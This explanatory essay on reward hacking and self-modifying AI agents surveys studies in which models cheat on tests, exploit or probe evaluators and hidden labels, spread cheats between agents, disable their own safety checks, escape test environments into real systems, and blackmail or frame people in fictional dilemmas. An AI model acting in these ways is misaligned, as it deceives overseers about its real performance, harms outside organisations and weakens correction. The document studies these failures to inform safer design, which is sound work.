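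More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported this in models trained on the company's own coding tasks. Outsiders could not check the result directly, because Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

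Like the Anthropic team, the researchers first taught the models about some possible cheats in one of two ways. They either described the cheats in the instructions and told the model not to use them, or left the cheats out of the instructions and trained the model on about 70,000 made-up documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that mentioned them. The models then practised on programming problems in an environment with three deliberate weaknesses. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as writing in the required format, whether or not the solution was genuine. Finally, the researchers gave the models six tests of unrelated misbehaviour.

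When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the instructions forbade it. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than cheating. The smaller Olmo model had the worst result in the document version, misbehaving in 12.8% of cases on average, mostly because of a 65% rate on one test about framing a colleague. Its comparison model, trained the same way but with no opportunity to cheat, had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the increase was less clearly significant than it looked. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The largest GPT-OSS model's misbehaviour hardly changed when the instructions described the cheats, and it fell when both methods were accidentally combined.

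In two of the four models, the documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, an effect the Anthropic team had not found in its own model. Reward hacking may therefore not have caused all of the later misbehaviour.

This is still evidence of more than a bad score, because framing a colleague does not help a model pass a coding test. Something the models learned in one setting affected what they did in another. But a lasting aim should show up more evenly, and this effect varied by model and was concentrated in one or two of the six tests.

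### Optimizing against a visible test

A search can also exploit its evaluator while the model inside it stays the same. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined thousands of attempts by agents to improve code step by step. The agents used three leading models and worked on optimization algorithms and code for graphics processors. They could see their results on a public set of tasks, but the researchers kept a more realistic set hidden.

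On the graphics-processor problems, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the public score without improving the hidden one, compared with 46.8% on the algorithm problems. The rate rose with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticize their own work cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the graphics-processor experiments, but had no consistent benefit on the algorithm problems and sometimes made matters worse.

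This definition of reward hacking is broad. It covers an agent that honestly tuned its code to the public tasks and got no benefit elsewhere, as well as one that deliberately exploited a flaw. The figures therefore measure how far the score drifted from its purpose but reveal little about what the agents were aiming at. They do count against the hope that running a fixed loop for longer only brings slower progress towards the same goal, because the extra steps increasingly went into widening the gap between the score and performance on the real task.

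Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give a closer view of how agents find such gaps. At Anthropic, they set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in alignment research: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The score measures how much of the difference between the two models a method recovers:

score = (student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher).

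A student scores 0.5 if it is right 70% of the time, the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

But some of the agents' other methods got around the problem instead of solving it. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed either model's judgement. They also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed some of the gaps, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight,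 around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers reported these tricks separately from the 0.97, which the agents achieved on a dataset chosen because it was harder to exploit. The method behind that score also worked on mathematics and coding data not used in the search. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The same agents therefore did real research and exploited the evaluator, depending on what the dataset allowed. Nothing here suggests that they had any aim beyond the score. But a general tendency to raise the score by any available means becomes a safety problem when some of those means are harmful.

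### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even a model whose weights never change can cheat far more among other agents than alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid told each agent not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model.

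Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check marked each submission accepted or rejected.

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The record contained an accepted cheat | 94% | 4%, with only honest work in the record |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32%, after an empty record |
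| A new problem for a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32%, after an empty record |
| A network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% | 2%, with no cheating neighbour |

The second and third rows help distinguish a habit from an aim. Agents that had seen a successful cheat often cheated again on a new problem, so they had not just copied a piece of code. But when a fresh agent took over with written notes, most of the effect disappeared. The tendency depended mainly on the conversation, and the model's weights were the same throughout. It also depended on the problem. On one of the two problems Vaid gave to the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

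Agents were influenced by what the system accepted as well as by other agents' examples. When lone agents were told in one sentence that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that sentence. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When they came afterwards, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the record had left the cheat unmarked.

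One exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may explain part of the difference, but warns against a general ranking of models because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

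A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that agents can start and spread a cheat without a planted example. According to tbreak, agents working on a shared set of mathematical problems had legitimately solved 37 when one of them found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The method spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes agents had used it on the remaining 34 problems. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit. Agents produced by one fixed procedure can therefore split into cheats and objectors, depending on what each one happens to see.

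### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026 several AI agents escaped their test environments, or misused the access they had, and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI disclosed the first case, the attack on Hugging Face that later alarmed Amodei, on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests.

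Some of the known causes lie in how people set up the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in the first three incidents to a mistake in configuring an outside company's test environment. In the UK test, staff deliberately gave the model internet access. In both cases, the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off so that testers could measure the models' abilities. Parekh reports that OpenAI had also made its models less likely to refuse such tasks. Its test environment was meant to be sealed, however, and the agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability.

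Such behaviour was rare in Anthropic's tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure excludes the later discovery. A low rate is also less reassuring when a developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

The agents' goal is less certain. OpenAI says its agents stayed narrowly focused on getting the test answers. If so, the incident was reward hacking with real-world effects, and the agents did not need a lasting aim to cause it. The agents also learned methods from one another through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear, because an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid could compare agents that had seen a cheat with agents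 that had not, but nobody can make that comparison for the incident.

### When good behaviour carries over

The same kind of generalization can also benefit people. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it took the harmful option in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

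| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining the harmful option in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A dataset of such explanations nearly three times as large | about 1% |

In one dataset, which did not resemble the test, a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, with no tools and no decision of its own to make. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest one in the table, with only one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Models trained on dilemmas like those in the test improved much less on that assessment, so their low rate of harmful choices made them look safer than they were.

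In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted when the researchers put similarly prepared models through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. In their view, when the model acted alone with tools, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including fiction about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was tied to that name, much as the CoinRun agent's success was tied to the right-hand side of the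 screen.

These findings are limited because the dilemmas are fictional and no set of tests covers every situation. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in an environment that encourages it. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful general assessment. It said that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training, several of which did not carry over, before finding training that did.

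A model's behavior outside its training conditions can also depend on the documents it was trained on before alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models showed different values in situations that the alignment training had not covered.

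### What a fixed loop guarantees about aims

A fixed loop applies the same selection rules to every candidate, so the people in charge can find a fault in the score, correct it and run the loop again to see what changes. Two runs may still produce systems with different tendencies. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model twice with the same document-based procedure, changing only the random numbers. One copy framed a colleague in 65% of cases and the other in 39%.

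Testing the finished system gives a firmer but limited guarantee. Suppose an agent collects the coin in all of 1,000 randomly generated levels. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails in fewer than 3 levels in 1,000, but only for levels from the same generator. If the coin is on the right in every test level, the tests give no information about what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else, no matter how many it passes.

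For a language model, the relevant conditions include the conversation so far, the notes in its memory and the work of other agents. The cheating rate of Vaid's agents rose from 4% to 94% when only the contents of a file changed. A developer who fixes the training loop, and even freezes the weights, still has to control or test these conditions. Varying the conditions during training seems to help more than any feature of the loop itself, based on the results with randomly placed coins and with advice on ethical dilemmas.

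None of these experiments shows that a fixed loop has produced a system with a lasting aim of its own. The spread from coding cheats to unrelated misbehaviour comes closest, but the effect varied with the model, the random numbers and the documents used in training. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents can do serious damage without such an aim if they are capable enough and have too few limits on how they pursue a test score.

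## What self-modification adds to the danger, and what fixed parts prevent

Fixed loops already produce agents that cheat, pursue the wrong aim outside training and occasionally break into real systems. A system that changes itself could add five dangers: its test results may go out of date, it may alter its own safeguards, it may change faster than people can check it, it may outgrow the data it learns from, and it may lose its original goals. Researchers have measured the decline in safety test results fairly well, but the evidence on the other hazards is a few incidents and some theory.

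### Test results that go out of date

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of agents before and after they changed. One coding agent, which used a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote notes on the strategies that worked. Another agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, went through 20 rounds in which a search program redesigned its workflow (the steps it follows on each task) to make it better at coding. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software.

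| What changed | Requests refused, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

Neither agent had practised anything harmful. The redesigned workflow had the model produce three solutions and then chose among them. When the request was harmful, this last step could favour a more detailed and more dangerous solution. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to. Choosing among several answers is a standard way to make a frozen model more capable, so a useful change can weaken safety even when it seems unrelated to safety.

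The decline could be gradual or sudden. Models that trained on coding problems they had set themselves became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed safe for 50 rounds of conversation, so a safety test at that point would have found no problem. Over the next 10 rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 it was much less safe.

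Some of the other results are weaker evidence of drift. Agents that made and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average, but Shao and colleagues give no figure for the same agents without the tools. Seven leading models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average when they had misleading memories to draw on, and never when they had no memories. The researchers had written those memories by hand, so the result shows that bad memories can lead to unsafe responses but not how often agents acquire them. The same caution applies to *MemEvoBench* (2026), where attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers removed a memory they had constructed.

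Simple repairs helped but did not restore the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

In all of these experiments, people set the rules for updating the agents' notes, tools, workflows or weights, and those rules stayed the same. The hazard therefore comes from lasting changes to the agent, which a fixed training loop also makes if it keeps running. A developer who runs such a loop knows when a new version exists and can test it before release, but an agent that updates itself during use may go through many versions that nobody tests.

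Lasting changes can also spread to other systems. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it in later work. A new model may then learn the workaround from records of that work, so deleting the original skill may not remove the problem. The paper therefore recommends testing each accepted update and the systems descended from it, as well as the current version. Developers also need records of where each change came from, because a fault found in several descendants could come from something else they share, not the update.

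### Edits that reach the safeguards

Even under fixed rules, a candidate program can tamper with its own evaluation, as when a GenProg program deleted the files containing the correct answers. Self-modification makes this problem worse because the code an agent can edit includes some of its safety checks. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent raised its score by disabling a check on its behaviour.

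In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran all agent-written code in isolated containers with no general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computation. They hid the final test tasks from the agents and logged every prompt, edit and result. They point out that hiding the test tasks keeps the answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the score used during the search.

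An edit can also improve the evaluator. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is Weco's own account of AIDE², the system that rewrites the company's research agent. The hidden scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on all test cases if a single one failed. The final agent included a small patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how the scoring script ran, and another agent might use the same access to weaken a test.

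### Changes that outpace review

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit or interpret them, and that precautions like theirs may become impractical as the systems grow more capable. The systems tested so far are not that fast. AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. At about 12 proposals a day, one person could have read them all.

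Self-modification makes agents harder to understand. Srikanth and colleagues describe the resulting agents as complex and difficult to interpret, and do not know which components improve performance and which are leftovers from earlier steps. By replaying one rule on past runs, the researchers found that it had never changed which candidate the agent chose. Someone reviewing the code could easily have counted it as a safeguard against lucky results, because it penalizes candidates whose scores are far from the median of the top group.

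If people had to approve every edit before the next one began, the system could not modify itself faster than they could review the changes, but it would have to wait for them. Seven approvals in eight days would take little time, but the delay would matter more for a system that makes edits more often. An automatic gate that accepts only clear improvements could reduce the number of edits people need to check.

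### A learner that outgrows its data

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a self-modifying learner can still learn reliably from data. A learner chooses a rule from a family of rules. The family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. A family with high capacity can fit almost any data, including coincidences, so a good fit is weak evidence that the chosen rule will work on new cases.

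In their example, each input is a number between −1 and 1, and the learner labels it plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. Lines can label two points in all four possible ways, but they can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because that takes two crossings. Their capacity is therefore 2. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times, so the capacity for degree d is d + 1.

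The learner can modify itself in two ways. It can switch to another method of fitting the polynomial, which leaves the capacity unchanged, or it can raise the degree by one. Raising the degree adds new rules and keeps all the old ones, so the best available fit to the existing data never gets worse. A learner that accepts every edit that looks useful may therefore keep raising the degree.

With m examples, a rule's error on new cases can exceed its error on the data by an amount of order √(capacity/m). For 10,000 examples, that is about 0.03 at capacity 10 and about 0.7 at capacity 5,000. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5, so with a margin of 0.7, even a rule that makes no errors on the data isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing on new cases.

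The main theorem is about guarantees that hold for any distribution of data. They still hold under self-modification if and only if all the rules the system could reach, taken together, have finite capacity. If the capacity is finite, a large enough sample gives any desired accuracy. If it is infinite, then for any sample size m the system can reach rules that label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Suppose the data are drawn evenly from those points and a coin flip decides each point's label. A sample of m examples misses at least half of the points. The learner can only guess their labels, so it gets at least a quarter of all cases wrong on average, even though some reachable rule gets every case right.

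Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A system that holds only one rule at a time always has a capacity of 0, but if it can swap that rule for any other after looking at the data, it can fit anything.

Wang and colleagues propose two gates that every edit must pass:

- Capacity: the new family of rules must lie within a reference family whose capacity has a fixed limit.
- Validation: on separate data, the new rule's error must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that an error on the validation data is likely to differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting.

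Suppose ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.01. If the old rule has a validation error of 0.20, the new one must reach 0.13 or lower. The old rule's true error is then at least 0.17 and the new one's is at most 0.16, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 0.01. A system that starts with a true error of 0.30 and cannot get below 0.10 can therefore make at most 20 edits.

The gates would also reject many real improvements. In this example, they would usually reject an edit that truly lowered the error by 0.03. The seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted raised its score by 0.075 in total, an average of about 0.01 each. That score measures something different from the error in this example, but gates this strict would probably have rejected most of those rewrites.

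The guarantee assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source, and that designers fix the reference family and thresholds before they look at the validation data. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that gathers its own data, or one that meets new conditions, as the CoinRun agent did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often work far better than such worst-case bounds predict.

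The theorem also doesn't favour fixed systems in general. It gives no guarantee for a fixed procedure that searches polynomials of every degree, but it does give one for a self-modifying learner with a cap on the degree. Finite memory limits the capacity of any real computer, but this is little help. If a rule can take up a gigabyte, the capacity limit is about 8 billion, which is far too high to give a useful guarantee with 10,000 examples.

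At least one part, the gate itself, does need protection. If a system can rewrite its gate, a weaker gate may look like an improvement because it lets more edits through, and the guarantee no longer holds. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or adding another gate to check edits to it. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, because the extra gate needs protection too.

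### Would a self-modifying agent keep its goals?

Low error on one kind of task also doesn't guarantee what a system will aim for on other kinds. According to a common argument, intelligent agents would protect their goals from change, because their future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it.

In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring explored possible exceptions with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. An agent is offered a large reward for rewriting itself as a much simpler program, such as one that repeats the same action forever. An agent that values only reward has good reason to accept, while one that values knowledge has reason to refuse because the simple program would learn very little.

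Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter argued in 2016 that the danger of self-modification depends on how an agent evaluates its own future. Suppose a robot's goal gives it one point for each room it cleans, and it cleans ten rooms a day. It could rewrite the goal to give itself 100 points a day whatever it does, and it would then stop cleaning.

| How the robot evaluates the rewrite | Points per day without the rewrite | Points per day with it | Result |
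|---|---|---|---|
| By the new goal | 10 | 100 | It rewrites the goal |
| By the current goal, assuming its behaviour will not change | 10 | 10 | It is indifferent and may rewrite the goal |
| By the current goal, allowing for the change in behaviour | 10 | 0 | It keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent evaluates changes as shown in the last row. The Gödel machine's proof requirement is meant to ensure that it evaluates changes this way.

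This analysis concerns idealized agents with explicit goals. A trained network may have no explicit goal to preserve, and its behaviour can shift without any decision to change it, as the customer-service agent's did. In systems such as Hyperagents, an outer procedure also chooses which versions to build on, whatever the agents prefer. Goal preservation would not always be good either, because an agent that had learned the wrong goal would have the same reason to protect it, even from people trying to correct it.

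### Hidden scores and fixed anchors

Rewriting an agent does not necessarily make it cheat more. Srikanth and colleagues tested three versions of the agent in AIDE² for reward hacking on code for graphics processors, a kind of task that the search had not used. Each version worked on speeding up small pieces of code, with only the speed of each piece run by itself as feedback. The researchers then put the code into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speedup remained. The starting agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. The rate for Weco's human-engineered agent was 39%.

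The selection method may have helped. An agent could see its results on public data while working on a task, but the outer loop accepted or rejected rewrites based on results on hidden data, so a rewrite that only made the agent better at exploiting the public score had no advantage in selection.

The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because Srikanth and colleagues do not report a comparison run that selected agents on public scores or identify which rewrites caused the drop. The final agent reminds the model in every request for code that a hidden test will score the result and that it should prefer robust solutions. This reminder could account for much of the improvement. The sample is also small. The final agent reward-hacked in 12 cases and the human-engineered agent in 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

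AIDE² is also only partly self-modifying. In the main run, the human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite, and the rule for accepting rewrites never changed. In a separate test, an evolved agent proposed the rewrites in three runs and the human-engineered agent did so in three others. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, so there is no sign that the evolved agent was better at proposing rewrites. The drop in reward hacking is therefore evidence that a fixed procedure can rewrite an agent without making it cheat more, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that control their own improvement.

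The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators change but judges them against an anchor, a fixed set of correct answers or human decisions. The program ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values, to avoid promoting one that was merely lucky. An evaluator that got 70 of 100 decisions right has an estimate of about 0.62. A challenger that got 8 of 10 right has an estimate of 0.53, so it does not replace the first. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate is within η of the true accuracy and the program picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, one replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most 2η.

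Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *who evaluates the evaluator* that the anchor prevents drift but also restricts evaluation to what the fixed answers can measure. For example, their AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Human decisions on human-written papers could not correct this bias, so the team also gave later reviewers credit for rejecting AI-written papers.

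Hiding a score makes it harder for agents to tune themselves to it, and an anchor keeps evaluators from drifting, but neither adds a measurement that the designers forgot. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks but doesn't check for permission violations may keep favouring unsafe updates. They suggest adding security checks to the rule for accepting changes. A check on refusals might have caught their decline in Shao's coding agents, whose updates aimed only at better coding.

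### Which parts to keep fixed

Experiments with self-modifying systems give some idea of how much capability each fixed part costs.

| Part kept fixed | Hazard it limits | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of parents | Agents steering the search towards their own descendants | None found in Hyperagents |
| Meta agent | Unreviewed changes to the improvement procedure | 11 points on SWE-bench in the Darwin Gödel Machine; no significant cost in Hyperagents' tests when people customized the fixed procedure |
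| Evaluator that scores agents | Falling standards | About 7 points on DeepSWE at low reasoning effort and 4 at high effort |
| Anchor for choosing evaluators | Gradual drift in the evaluators | Not measured |

The case for a fixed rule is strongest for choosing parents, the existing agents from which new ones are made. Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. Average test scores on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. In every run, the agents rediscovered a standard method of balancing strong candidates against neglected ones, then added complications that made the rule less reliable. Agents that started from the researchers' rule might have done better.

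It is harder to decide whether the evaluator should be fixed, because changing it can bring real gains but is also the most direct way to produce false ones. The Red Queen system is a reasonable compromise because it lets evaluators change while keeping the anchor fixed.

Isolation, restricted permissions, spending limits and logs are easier to justify, because they reduce the harm an agent can do without restricting how it solves a problem. They hinder the agent more when the work requires the internet or access to other systems. Designers must also ensure that agents cannot reach the parts that are supposed to stay fixed, as the patch in AIDE² did.

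### Rules for locked and adaptive systems

Medical regulators have already had to decide how much a product may change after approval. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the AI devices it had authorized typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers generally had to apply again to make significant changes to such a device.

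A US law from December 2022 also lets a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

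The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers will have to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and again after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment will not count as substantial modifications. The provider will also have to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

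These rules resemble the two gates that Wang and colleagues propose. The plan limits which changes are possible, and each change must pass tests to be accepted. This approach suits changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. For example, a plan for retraining a program that reads medical scans could specify the new data and the minimum accuracy. A plan for an agent that invents its own tools could not list every edit, but it could state which parts the agent may change, which tests each version must pass and when to go back to an earlier version. It would also have to cover memory, because notes alone made the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested less safe.
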